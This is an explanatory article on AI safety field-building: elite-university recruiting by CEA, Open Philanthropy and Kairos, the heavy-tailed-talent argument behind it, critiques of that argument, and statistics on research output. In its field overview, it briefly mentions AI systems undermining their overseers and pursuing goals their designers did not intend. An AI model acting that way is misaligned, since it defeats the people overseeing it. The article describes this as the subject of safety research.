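# Recruiting for AI safety at elite universities, and the argument that research talent is heavy-tailed

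## The recruiting strategy and the argument behind it

Since the late 2010s, philanthropic funders have concentrated much of their recruiting for AI safety, and for the closely tied effective altruism movement, on student groups at a few selective universities, including Harvard, MIT, Stanford, Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge. These universities admit a small share of their applicants, mainly on academic record. The funders say they recruit there because a small number of people produce most of the impact, and these people are unusually common at such universities. Critics reply that admission also tracks family income and prestige, so the funders overlook able people elsewhere and end up with a narrower field than they need.

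### AI safety and the people who pay for it

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction, or their operators losing control of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides the field into four areas. Risk assessment measures what a system can do and how it might fail. Work on trustworthy systems covers specifying a system's purpose, building it, and verifying that it behaves as specified. Control means monitoring a running system and intervening when it goes wrong, even when the system is capable enough to undermine its overseers. Societal resilience, which the 2026 edition made a separate area, prepares institutions for failures and misuse that the other measures don't prevent.

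The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which has roots in effective altruism, reports in its guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* that only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. The guide attributes part of this growth to public interest in AI and much of the rest to field-building, which means bringing people, money and institutions into a research field rather than doing the research. Field-builders run courses and fellowships, advise people on careers, organise conferences and rent shared offices.

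They usually justify this with the multiplier argument. Asya Bergal, who makes grants for field-building, compares spending a small amount of time on your own research with spending it persuading an equally talented friend to do research for the rest of their life. Persuading the friend nearly doubles your lifetime contribution. Bergal notes that the argument depends on how good your own work would have been and how easily people of that talent can be persuaded.

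Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or a given career. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, date the name to a group of Oxford academics in 2011 and say the movement merged interests in better reasoning, more efficient charity and the long-run future of civilisation. Organised worry about AI is older. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, at first to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, and it turned to the dangers in 2005. During the 2010s the two communities came to share members, ideas and donors. The research field now extends beyond the movement. Contributors to the Singapore Consensus, for example, include staff of Alibaba, Microsoft and the Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes. But recruiting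 at universities is still done largely by organisations that grew up inside effective altruism or on its funders' money.

The largest of those funders is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, from malaria vaccines to farm animal welfare, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building together of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with 2026 on track to exceed $1 billion.

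Coefficient Giving calls field-building "capacity building". When Bergal described the capacity building team in 2026, it had 11 staff, a third of the organisation's AI grantmakers. It gave away over $150 million in 2025, but it also covers other global catastrophes, so that sum is not simply part of the $351 million. Student groups receive only some of the money. The team's biggest grantees also include research fellowships, online courses, a training scheme for journalists and office space in Berkeley and London.

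Student groups devoted to effective altruism apply for funding to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports the movement's groups and conferences. Groups devoted to AI safety applied directly to Open Philanthropy until July 2025, when it handed that job to Kairos, a nonprofit founded in 2024. Kairos has since raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to fund all its programmes for two years, and its plans include helping to start new groups at top universities (Kairos, 2026).

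### What a student group does

Most groups begin with a reading group or an "introductory fellowship", a short discussion course. CAIAC's *Technical Fellowship* is typical. Small groups meet once a week for eight weeks, with dinner provided and no work outside the meetings. Topics include interpretability (trying to work out what a neural network is computing internally) and goal misgeneralisation (when a system learns a goal its designers didn't intend and pursues it in new settings). Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST) runs a somewhat more advanced course, the *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, which assumes familiarity with basic machine learning and has drawn undergraduates, graduate students and postdocs.

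Students who stay interested go on to retreats and workshops. The Harvard group and its MIT counterpart have held some jointly, at which members met researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory. Organisers and researchers steer the keenest students towards research programmes such as MATS, which trains people for careers in AI safety and accepts between 4% and 7% of applicants. Bergal describes one student, Adam, who joined the Harvard reading group on arriving at college and made most of his close friends there. He met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood at a retreat and later did MATS at Redwood. He took time off from his degree and has worked at the laboratory since.

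A group of this kind is cheap to run. Kairos offers $500 to start one, then pays for meals, rooms and other expenses under a budget that the organisers draw up with a mentor. Only 37 of the top 100 American universities have a group, according to the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a 2026 project to find founders for new ones.

### The argument in six premises

The multiplier argument supports recruiting, but it doesn't explain why to recruit at selective universities. People who favor recruiting there have mostly made their case in pieces, in job advertisements, forum posts and footnotes. Put in order, their argument is as follows.

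1. Impact is heavy-tailed: a small share of people account for a large share of the total.
2. Recruiters can partly identify the people in that tail in advance.
3. Those people are dense at selective universities.
4. Students there are at an age when their careers are still open.
5. Many of them will later hold influence.
6. So the next dollar of recruiting money does most good there.

80,000 Hours uses the heavy tail to explain why hiring in AI safety is so lopsided. Some jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but few have what the employer wants, and those few tend to get several offers. The gap between the best candidate and the second-best can therefore be wide, and adding one more very able person to the field is quite valuable. If people differed little in how much they went on to contribute, a recruiter's best strategy would be to reach as many people as possible at the lowest cost, and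 there would be less reason to prefer one campus to another.

Recruiters also have to recognise such people before they have accomplished much. Kairos explicitly assumes heavy-tailed returns to talent and therefore concentrates on the participants it judges most promising, perhaps the top tenth in its research mentoring programme and the top 30% among the organisers of student groups. Organisers do the same on a smaller scale. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* (Khire, yix and colleagues, 2026) advises other groups to look deliberately for potential talent in their introductory course and to invest heavily in the people they find.

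The third premise is that a university's admissions office has already done the first round of this sorting. In its 2021 announcement of the Campus Specialist programme, which hired people to build up student groups full time, CEA wrote that hundreds of thousands of talented, ambitious and altruistic people were clustered at the world's top universities. It added that university is the last time most people seriously consider so many possible careers. In support, it cited an Open Philanthropy survey whose respondents had, on average, first encountered the movement's ideas at college age.

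The fifth premise concerns influence, which is separate from research ability. A future minister or investor could matter a great deal to AI safety without ever doing research, so this premise would give funders a reason to focus on Oxford or Harvard even if the students there were no abler than students elsewhere. CEA applied it when choosing its focus universities, which were to get extra staff, money and support. Besides university rankings, CEA considered how many politicians, very rich people and prize winners each university had produced.

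The best-known statement of the case comes from Claire Zabel, whom CEA quoted in the same announcement. Zabel had by then made tens of millions of dollars of grants to build up effective altruism, and now leads Coefficient Giving's planning for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years. Zabel said top universities were possibly "the single best overall situation" anywhere for recruiting people to effective altruism. Zabel knew of nowhere else with so high "a density of extremely gifted people (and people who will become very influential)", together for years at what seemed "the critical age for taking on new values and career plans".

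Those sentences contain premises 3 to 6 and assume the first two. They are about recruiting for effective altruism in general, from what Zabel called a longtermist perspective, which gives great weight to the effects of present choices on the far future. AI safety groups later adopted the same reasoning and drew on the same funders. Zabel also gave a rough monetary value for recruiting, advising strong organisers to do it rather than take a lucrative job and donate the proceeds, even if they could have given away more than $500,000 a year.

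CEA went further and estimated what a full-time organiser on one of these campuses was worth. It supposed that a very good one would help produce about ten people a year who went on to highly effective careers, and that each would create $2 million of additional value a year for 40 years. It then applied a discount rate of 20%. If a year's delay takes a fifth off the value of anything, 40 years of work are worth about four years' output today:

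0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … + 0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 4

That makes $8 million a person and $80 million for the ten. CEA expected the programme's counterfactual impact, the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it, to be several times smaller, because some of the ten would have found their way to the same work without an organiser. But even a tenth of $80 million is a hundred times the top of the starting salary range that CEA offered in the United States, $66,900 to $80,000. This estimate applies only to a selective campus. The claim that the same organiser would achieve less at a large state university depends on premises 3 to 5.

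### The main objection

Family income, schooling and the pull of a famous name, as well as ability, affect who applies to a selective university and who gets in. A funder who recruits there inherits all of these filters, including those unrelated to research. The method therefore systematically misses able students who could not afford to apply, stayed near home, or grew up in another country. It also narrows the field, because people of similar background and training tend to notice similar problems, and today's recruits choose later ones. These omissions matter more if research talent is heavy-tailed, because a few exceptional people would then account for most of the progress, and overlooking even one because of where they studied would be a serious loss.

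Some people within the movement raised parts of this objection in comments on CEA's announcement. One feared that an organisation that hired from a small elite early on would entrench that elite in a movement meant to be global. Another pointed out that it is much harder for French or German students to attend these universities than for British or American students, so the outreach in effect sets a higher bar for foreigners. Campos and Schiff call the AI risk community an elite-led project, in contrast to mass movements such as environmentalism, and report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". They trace that criticism more to the founders' intellectual habits than to their social class.

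Much of the disagreement is about whether the share of a university's students above some bar of ability matters more than the number of them. Penn State's share is far lower than Princeton's, but a commenter who had studied at both noted that Penn State's honours college had similar admission test scores to Princeton and about half as many undergraduates. A defender of CEA's choice answered that the share matters more because there are few organisers.

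Evidence about what graduates achieve needs similar care. Graduates may do well because the university admitted people who would have done well anyway (a selection effect) or because attending helped them (a treatment effect). If the effect is purely selection, a funder looking only for research ability can still recruit at the university, but an equally able student whom it turned down would be just as good a recruit. If attendance itself gives students opportunities, as the premise about influence suggests it might, the two students would no longer be equally good recruits.

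Finally, the two premises depend on identifying exceptional people at different times. Citation counts and prizes can show ex post, after the results are in, that a few researchers produced most of the important work, which bears on the first premise. The second premise requires that someone could have picked out those researchers ex ante, before the results, when they were 19.

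## How funders came to concentrate on a few universities

### Volunteer groups and the first grants

The first effective altruism groups were clubs students ran in their spare time. Oxford had an early start because Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, began there in 2009, followed by CEA in 2011. Students at Cambridge, Harvard and Stanford also set up groups well before those at most other universities. Recruiting was awkward. At Harvard's fair for student societies, members invited passers-by to choose which of three charities should receive a dollar. Ben Kuhn, then co-president of the Harvard group, admitted in a 2014 blog post that the idea "seemed crazy", a line quoted in The Harvard Crimson's 2023 article *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*

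A volunteer group lasts only as long as someone on campus wants to run it. The leading members of Stanford's group graduated and moved away, and the group became largely inactive in 2016. For a few years it had one active member and held some events, but nobody made it a priority and no newcomer became deeply involved. CEA later guessed that the movement had lost several people as valuable as the 2015 members because of this lapse, and gave this as a reason to employ organisers full time.

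The group recovered after 2019, when one member began to prepare successors, and within a year it was among the largest in the movement. Students and faculty also founded the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which runs summer research and a class on preventing human extinction. According to the EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, it launched on 15 May 2020, and Open Philanthropy had given it more than $1.5 million by June 2022.

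CEA began paying organisers in 2018 through Community Building Grants to groups in cities, countries and universities. According to CEA's *Our history*, the grants totalled nearly $900,000 in 2019, and by 2020 they supported full-time organisers in 20 locations.

### The focus universities

In August 2020 CEA closed the programme to nearly all new applicants to review it. Open hiring rounds for New York City and Cambridge University had produced strong organisers that year, but the rounds took up much of a small team's time. In 2021 CEA decided to pay organisers only in a few cities and countries and at a set of focus universities, where it could give each group intensive support.

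CEA chose nearly all the cities and countries because they already had many committed members. In choosing universities, it gave the most weight to their record of producing influential graduates, ahead of rankings. It also gave some weight to the record and plans of the existing group, and to regions whose global influence was growing fast.

In early 2021, CEA named 16 universities: twelve in the United States (Harvard, Swarthmore, Georgetown, Stanford, Yale, Princeton, MIT, Caltech, Berkeley, Chicago, Columbia and Penn), three in Britain (Oxford, Cambridge and the London School of Economics), and Hong Kong. Of the American universities, only Berkeley is public. The list covered 19 groups because some universities had more than one. Harvard, for example, had a separate group at its law school.

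The list was aimed more at finding people who would become influential than at finding future researchers. CEA counted Nobel prizes, which are evidence about research, but none of its stated criteria measured strength in computer science or AI. The list included Swarthmore, a small undergraduate college, but not Carnegie Mellon, one of the world's main centres of AI research. One commenter suggested adding Carnegie Mellon, UCLA, Johns Hopkins and Cornell, partly for their strength in AI. Few people questioned the principle, and even a commenter who attacked the choice of cities wrote that prioritising top universities "makes perfect sense".

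Groups elsewhere could still get money for expenses from CEA, and they could ask the EA Infrastructure Fund, a separate grantmaker within the movement, to pay their organisers. CEA expected to add universities to its list as its staff grew.

By mid-November 2021 CEA had added Brown, and the 17 universities had about 17 full-time equivalents between them. (One full-time equivalent is the working time of one full-time employee, whether supplied by one person or several.) The last column of the table marks the universities that CEA singled out again three years later.

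| University | Organisers, November 2021 (full-time equivalents) | Pilot university, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 3.5 | Yes |
| Oxford | 2.0 | Yes |
| Berkeley | 1.9 | Yes |
| Yale | 1.9 | Yes |
| Harvard | 1.375 | Yes |
| Stanford | 1.3 | Yes |
| MIT | 1.125 | Yes |
| Columbia | 1.0 | Yes |
| Penn | 0.875 | Yes |
| LSE | 0.75 | No |
| Swarthmore | 0.75 | No |
| Brown | 0.25 | No |
| Georgetown | 0.25 | No |
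| Chicago | 0.15 | Yes |
| Caltech | 0 | No |
| Hong Kong | 0 | No |
| Princeton | 0 | No |

Cambridge and Oxford had almost a third of the staff, and three universities had none, although CEA thought that each of the 17 universities on the list had room for at least two full-time organisers. Listed universities were eligible for funding, but they got an organiser only if someone wanted the job there.

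### Campus Specialists, 2021 to 2022

In the autumn of 2021 CEA replaced its grants at these universities with jobs. The grants had lasted a year at a time, and some recipients found the insecurity distressing. Others had only part-time funding and needed a second job. CEA employed Campus Specialists for at least two years, at a starting salary of £42,200 to £46,300 in Britain, and let them spend 30% of the working week on other projects. Students could take paid internships alongside their degrees.

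CEA wanted at least a dozen top universities to have a "Campus Centre" by 2024. Each would have an office, a full-time team and dozens of engaged students, and would help at least eight people a year start careers working on what CEA considered the world's most important problems. CEA told applicants that someone who founded a centre could be managing a multi-million-dollar budget within three years.

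Part of CEA's confidence came from Open Philanthropy's survey of people with promising careers. By the survey's measure, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40% to 55% of the impact of local groups of any kind. But those four groups were also among the oldest. Several others at selective universities started only in 2016 or later, so some of the gap may exist because the four had more time to have an impact.

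The programme lasted less than a year. In 2022 CEA closed it, along with the rest of its work for focus universities, citing management reasons. Its groups team had been trying to serve focus universities, new university groups and city groups at once. Demand from the focus universities for basic services had more than tripled in a year, leaving little time to try anything new. Organisers had asked for managers and stable careers, but weekly calls with a remote manager helped them less than CEA had hoped.

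In January 2022 CEA surveyed full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford, who rated its services less useful on average (4.2 out of 7) than those of other organisations (5.1). CEA cautioned that it had split its own services into smaller items, which may have lowered their scores. It also worried that its presence discouraged others from experimenting at these universities.

CEA described the closure as a tactical shift and said that it, Open Philanthropy and the EA Infrastructure Fund were as keen on focus universities as before. One way of employing people at those universities had failed, so the closure is weak evidence on whether selective universities were the right places to recruit.

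### Open Philanthropy drops the list

Open Philanthropy took over the funding with two new schemes. The University Organizer Fellowship paid for part-time and full-time organisers and their groups' expenses at any university in any country. The Century Fellowship gave a small number of people early in their careers more than $100,000 a year for two years, whether or not they worked with students. Fellows who supported student groups automatically got a further $100,000 a year for the groups' expenses, according to Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship*. The first cohort cost about $1.9 million over two years, according to its *Century Fellowship 2022 Cohort*.

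Open Philanthropy mostly picked people, whereas CEA had first picked universities. When Bergal and Zabel explained the schemes in August 2022, Open Philanthropy had assessed 78 organisers and offered money to 47. Bergal and Zabel wanted organisers who were open-minded and knew their subject. Bergal thought an organiser with a weak grasp of the ideas was riskier if they were ambitious, because they could misrepresent the ideas to more people. Bergal was willing to lower the standard in places far from any existing community, since fewer people there would have come across the ideas and a better organiser was unlikely to turn up soon.

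The fellowship spread well beyond the focus universities. By April 2024 Open Philanthropy had recommended about $5.9 million through it in more than a hundred places, including Hanoi University of Science and Technology, Lupane State University in Zimbabwe, Louisiana State, the University of Utah, Harvard and Oxford. However, the published list does not break the sum down by university, so a few campuses may still have received much of it.

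Student groups also had fewer places to apply for funding. *The EAIF is discontinuing most university group funding* says that the EA Infrastructure Fund, which had been paying for groups outside CEA's list, would refer them to Open Philanthropy instead. A student at an unlisted university was now eligible for the same fellowship as one at Harvard, but had lost a second funder that might have judged the application differently.

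### Groups devoted to AI safety

The new fellowship also funded groups that were not about effective altruism. Zabel argued that most people working on the long-term future found that route natural because they had arrived through the movement's philosophy, but that someone new to the evidence about AI would probably just raise the subject with the people best placed to work on it. An AI safety group could also attract students who wanted to prevent a catastrophe but had no interest in calculating how to do the most good.

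Harvard students had started such a group that spring. The Harvard AI Safety Team, later renamed the AI Safety Student Team, grew out of a semester of dinners, reading groups and free copies of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival. The organisers wrote individually to people they already knew to be interested, and nearly all of them joined. Members had to be considering a career in the field. The group met for two hours on Monday evenings. Members ate dinner together and spent about half the meeting silently reading research papers before discussing them, so everyone had done the reading without needing homework.

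Three months later the group had more than 15 active members. Its founders gave much of the credit to the earlier outreach, which had supplied people who were already interested. Universities where effective altruists had been recruiting for years therefore had an advantage when funders began to support AI safety groups, because they already had contacts, experienced organisers and an audience.

MIT, Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge all ran an introductory course on AI safety in 2022. Recent graduates worked full time with the Oxford and Cambridge groups, and Berkeley's effective altruists ran their own AI safety activities. But the course had also reached Georgia Tech, Virginia, Northwestern and the Mila institute in Montreal, none of which were on CEA's list. The curriculum was public, and an organiser needed only a few facilitators and an application form to run it. One organiser counted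 about 16 university groups with substantial AI safety activities in 2022, and there were about 30 by November. More than 80 universities had an effective altruism group at the time.

### Ten pilot universities

In 2024 CEA again focused on a named list of universities. In July it began giving extra help to 15 organisers from groups at ten universities: Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Penn, Oxford and Cambridge. The help included summer mentoring, a planning retreat in August and a workshop in Boston. Joris, McCurdy and Dial (2024) announced the scheme publicly on 30 October in *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program*.

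All ten had been focus universities, and together they had accounted for 88% of the paid staff time in November 2021. The new list left out Hong Kong, the only earlier focus university outside the United States and Britain. CEA defined "top universities" as those where a high concentration of graduates become influential leaders, thinkers and philanthropists, a test close to the one it had used in 2021. Joris Pijpers, who ran the university team, expressed sadness that a small fraction of people had "such outsized opportunities to shape the world", but thought CEA should still try to reach them.

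CEA continued to help groups everywhere, and in 2024 its general mentoring programme had 189 organisers from 34 countries. But its university team had fewer than three full-time employees, and the team announced in *Uni Groups Team's quick takes* that it would not run its usual winter retreat and summer internship. It wanted the time for mentoring and for hiring staff, including someone to lead the pilot.

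*Joris P's quick takes* reported that groups at the ten universities received an average of 32 applications each for their introductory courses in the autumn of 2024, up from 14 a year earlier. Two of the groups had received none in 2023. CEA later published figures for the whole of 2025, which allow a comparison with the groups in its general programme.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates of introductory courses, pilot universities | 113 | 235 |
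| Graduates of introductory courses, general programme | about 650 | about 700 |
| Highly engaged members, pilot universities | 36 | 84 |
| Highly engaged members, general programme | about 200 | about 275 |

The number of course graduates at the pilot universities rose by 108% (CEA's table gives 209%, which does not match its counts). The pilot universities' share of highly engaged members in the two programmes rose from 15% to 23%. CEA's goal for June 2027 is for at least ten groups to each have eight new highly engaged people and 50 course graduates a year. If all ten groups were still taking part in 2025, they averaged about eight highly engaged members (not necessarily new) and 24 graduates.

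These figures don't show whether the pilot groups grew because of their students or because of the support they received. The pilot groups had more mentoring than the others, and some were rebuilding from almost nothing, so groups at less selective universities might have grown as fast with the same help. CEA was not trying to test this, so it did not offer them that help. In *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), CEA says it favoured some programmes, including the pilot universities, for their "high talent density", even where they added few people to its totals.

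The same account lists Stanford's effective altruism group among those that CEA revived in 2025. CEA had held up the group as one of two models for the pilot because of its work in 2020. The group had now lapsed and recovered twice in ten years. A selective university brings in able students every autumn, but that doesn't guarantee that any of them will take over the group.

### Who pays the organisers

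At the end of 2024 Open Philanthropy stopped funding effective altruism groups and handed them back to CEA. It said that grants to student groups took a lot of work to do well, and that CEA was already mentoring the same organisers. It kept funding the AI safety groups for the time being, but stopped paying undergraduates to run them. It still paid for food, retreats, graduate students' time and sometimes office space.

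This reversed an argument Zabel had made two years before. Zabel had reasoned that good organisers made such a difference that raising their pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worthwhile if it made a very strong group even five percentage points more likely. By late 2024, undergraduate organisers in the United States typically received $21 to $27 an hour. Open Philanthropy still thought the stipends were valuable, but few other student societies paid their organisers, and it did not want students who were already explaining unusual ideas to have to defend their wages too.

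One commenter replied that the change would favour students whose families could support them. Running a group had become a common way into jobs in the movement, but under the new rules a student had to get into a university with a group, or start a group, and then work for it unpaid. A student who needed paid work might have to pass this up. The commenter suggested keeping stipends for organisers with financial need.

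### Kairos and the search for founders

Kairos was already advising AI safety groups when it took over their funding. Open Philanthropy granted it $886,285 in October 2024 for advising, workshops and mentoring (Longterm Wiki, *Kairos Project*). Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) announced the transfer on 22 July in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*. Open Philanthropy said organisers had benefited from more active support than it could give them.

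The Pathfinder Fellowship combined that money with Kairos's existing mentoring. Kairos kept admission standards and funding levels roughly where Open Philanthropy had set them. According to Kairos, the fellowship had 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries in the autumn of 2025, an average of little more than one per university. CEA's focus list never had more than a third as many universities.

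The $50 million that Kairos raised in 2026 allowed it to expand much faster. Its staff grew from three in January to 12, with a target of 18 by the end of the year, and Pathfinder grew from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100 (Kairos, 2026). The money funds student groups, workshops, a planned incubator for new organisations, and SPAR, Kairos's remote research programme. Kairos also plans to fund regional organisers who can each help many groups, and to send experienced organisers to stay with new ones.

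Kairos is spending more on students partly because they now seem to become useful sooner. It once estimated that its most promising participants would take one to three years to have an impact, but now estimates five to nine months. It thinks people are changing careers faster because the problem seems more urgent. The estimate covers only the participants Kairos rates most highly, so it gives little idea of what happens to the average member of a student group.

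Kairos also argued in April 2026 that AI safety now needed generalists, people who can start and run projects, more than researchers. This weakens part of the argument for focusing on selective universities, because evidence that the best researchers cluster at a few of them would not show that good founders and managers do too.

Funding was available to students anywhere, but most of the top 100 American universities still had no AI safety group. Chin and Rodskog began the AI Safety Seeding Initiative on 16 July 2026 with funding from Kairos (*Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, 2026). The initiative estimated that even among the top 30, universities without a group had about 200,000 students.

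It attributes this to how groups begin. A founder must already know about AI safety despite attending a university with no group to introduce the subject. The founder must also have heard of Pathfinder and be willing to put in the time and speak in public, usually alone. The initiative therefore looks for likely founders on social media and through personal contacts, interviews them for 20 minutes, and helps them find partners and apply for funding.

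The initiative's 36 priority universities and colleges are a more varied set than CEA ever named. They include Duke, Johns Hopkins and Williams, but also Penn State, Michigan State, Brigham Young, and two historically Black institutions, Howard and Spelman. The initiative still started from a ranking, though, and asks for referrals from "strong" universities. The list also includes Penn and Swarthmore, which CEA made focus universities in 2021, but five years later neither had an AI safety group.

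## How unequal research output is and how far it can be predicted

The case for recruiting at selective universities assumes that research output is very unequal and that recruiters can partly tell in advance who will produce most of it. Researchers have measured this inequality in many occupations, including science. There is less evidence on prediction, and most of it comes from studies of people who already had a record of achievement.

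### Normal, lognormal and power-law distributions

Adult height roughly follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Many small influences add up, most people end up near the average, and extreme values are very rare. The tallest 1% of American men account for only about 1.1% of the combined height of all American men.

Output follows a lognormal distribution if its logarithm is normal, which tends to happen when influences multiply instead of adding. A single number, s, the standard deviation of the logarithm of output, determines how unequal the distribution is. Write Φ(x) for the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above the mean. One person in a hundred lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and the share of all output that comes from the top 1% is

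Φ(s − 2.33)

With s = 0.1 the top 1% produce 1.3% of the total, so people hardly differ. With s = 1 they produce 9%, and with s = 2 they produce 37%.

In a power-law (or Pareto) distribution, the share of people whose output exceeds a level y is proportional to 1/yᵃ. Doubling y cuts the number of people above it by the same factor, however high y already is. If a is greater than 1, the top fraction p of people hold p^(1 − 1/a) of total output. With a = 1.16, the top 20% hold 80% (the 80/20 rule) and the top 1% hold 53%.

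Lognormal and power-law data are hard to tell apart. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the upper tail of a power law is a straight line. A lognormal tail curves downwards, but often so gently that it looks straight over the range of the data. Daniel and Todd's 2021 review for the effective altruism movement, *How much does performance differ between people?*, cites a reanalysis by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman of 24 data sets in which earlier researchers had reported power laws. A power law fitted seven of them poorly, and in all but one of the other 17, a different curve fitted about as well.

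The choice of curve matters most for people more exceptional than any in the data. Daniel and Todd note that the effective altruism movement had between 1,000 and 10,000 members, too few to show how much a one-in-a-million member would achieve. Even when the type of curve and the data are the same, different software can give different estimates. For the number of weeks that authors spent on the New York Times fiction bestseller list, two packages gave a = 1.08 and a = 1.20. The top 1% of authors account for 71% of the weeks under the first estimate and 46% under the second.

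Daniel and Todd advise comparing top shares, which can be calculated for any distribution of positive numbers, rather than simply asking whether a distribution is heavy-tailed. By their mathematical definition, every lognormal distribution is heavy-tailed, even one with s = 0.1, which is nearly indistinguishable from a bell curve. Top shares do, however, depend on which people are counted. Many people publish one or two papers during a doctorate and then leave research, so output is more unequal among everyone who has ever published than among career scientists.

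### From mail carriers to start-ups

The table gives top shares for several kinds of output, mostly from Daniel and Todd's review. All are measured ex post.

| Output, and the people compared | Top 10% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' equity, start-ups funded by Y Combinator | not given | over 80% |
| Weeks on the fiction bestseller list, authors with at least six | 68% | 46% |
| Citations to papers in *Nature*, scientists roughly above average | 51% | 26% |
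| Career citations, scientists with long careers | 34% | 7.2% |
| Papers written, scientists with long careers | 24% | 4.0% |
| Output of cooks and similar workers (recalculated) | 16% | 1.9% |
| Output of mail carriers and similar workers (recalculated) | 13% | 1.5% |

In Daniel and Todd's review, the top workers' shares of output in ordinary jobs are about twice what its other numbers imply. The review gives the top 1% of cooks 3.7% of output and the top 1% of mail carriers 3.0%, and 80,000 Hours' summary of it, *How much do people differ in productivity?*, repeats a range of 3% to 4%. But the review also puts the standard deviation of cooks' output at 32% of the mean, and says a cook at the 99th percentile produces only 1.7 times as much as the median cook. In a normal distribution with that spread, the top 1% produce 1.9% of output. The corrected figures show that scientists are clearly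 more unequal in the number of papers they write than cooks are in their output, whereas Daniel and Todd concluded from the original figures that there was hardly any difference.

Even so, science is far less unequal than start-ups. A career scientist in the top 1% receives about seven times the average number of citations, while a founder in the top 1% of the Y Combinator sample holds more than 80 times the average equity. Anyone who uses start-ups as a guide to research is therefore assuming a much heavier tail than the citation data show.

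80,000 Hours suggests that in a heavy-tailed field, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply someone's expected output several times. The gain is smaller in the review's figures for career citations, where a scientist at the 80th percentile has 2.1 times the median and one at the 90th has 3.1 times.

Two considerations favour the recruiters. First, citations to papers in *Nature* are much more unequal than citations in general, and Daniel and Todd suspect that output often becomes more unequal within highly selected groups, though they don't know how general this is. Second, the career scientists in the table had all published for at least 20 years, whereas a student organiser chooses among 19-year-olds, many of whom will never publish anything. The students' eventual research output must therefore vary more than the scientists' output.

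### The dispute over power laws

Organisational psychologists long assumed that job performance was normally distributed, and some adjusted supervisors' ratings to make them fit. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, challenged this assumption with 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. For the researchers, they counted how many articles each author had published in the five leading journals of each of 54 academic fields between January 2000 and June 2009. They then fitted a normal curve and a power law to the data for each field, and the power law fitted better in all 54.

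O'Boyle and Aguinis compared only a power law and a bell curve, so their test could show only that the power law fit better than the bell curve. Their sample also excluded everyone who had published nothing in those journals, so nobody in it could have fewer than one article. If most had exactly one, the counts couldn't form a symmetrical bell, however ability is distributed.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2013) that the extreme skew might come from the measures used. They set out seven conditions a measure must meet before it can support conclusions about the distribution of performance. In professional basketball, for example, career points are very unequal, but Beck and colleagues' data on points per minute on court have no heavy tail. One explanation, from mathbabe's *if you redefine performance magical things happen* (2015), is that all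 professionals are extremely good, but a slightly better player gets more time on court and so scores more points.

Aguinis later revised the original claim. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) compared how well seven types of distribution fitted 229 samples. A pure power law fitted best in only five samples, and a lognormal in 13. In 171, or 75%, the best fit was a distribution whose tail eventually falls off exponentially, so extreme performers are rarer than a power law would predict. Mathematics and statistics were lognormal, physics was one of the five power laws, and computer science had an exponential tail. For most of the 54 academic fields, however, the first two of the three rules for choosing a distribution did not identify a single best fit.

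Joo and colleagues also inferred a cause from each shape. They take a lognormal to mean that past success leads to more success, and an exponential tail to mean that some people accumulate output at a faster steady rate. This inference is weak because different processes can produce the same curve, as *A Dynamic Network Model to Explain the Development of Excellent Human Performance* argues about achievement in science, sport and the arts. Daniel and Todd gave this body of research little weight because they doubted its statistical methods. Still, these studies establish that countable research output is usually lopsided, and that a pure power law is a poor default assumption.

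### Where heavy tails come from

Small differences in ability can produce large differences in output when the effects of several abilities multiply. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley suggested that publishing a paper requires eight abilities, including finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and writing adequately. Someone 25% better than a colleague at each would publish about six times as much (1.25⁸). If the effects added instead, the same person would publish 25% more. Shockley offered this as speculation, and the studies of ordinary jobs that Daniel and Todd cite tend to support addition. Multiplying only a few factors also creates little inequality. If output were the product of two independent traits, each distributed like IQ scores, the top 1% would produce just 1.6% of the total.

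Small differences in reliability can also produce large differences in output when a project has many steps and one failure ruins it. The economist Michael Kremer called this O-ring production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. If a project has 20 such steps, a person who gets each one right 95% of the time finishes 36% of projects, while someone who gets each one right 99% of the time finishes 82%. In Kremer's model, the most reliable workers also gather in the same few organisations, because a careless colleague would waste their work.

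Other causes amplify differences after the work is done. Any number of people can read the same paper, so the best one can attract nearly all the readers even if it is only slightly better than the next. Early success also brings money, collaborators and attention, which make further success easier. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect. Luck alone can also produce a heavy tail, as it does in a lottery.

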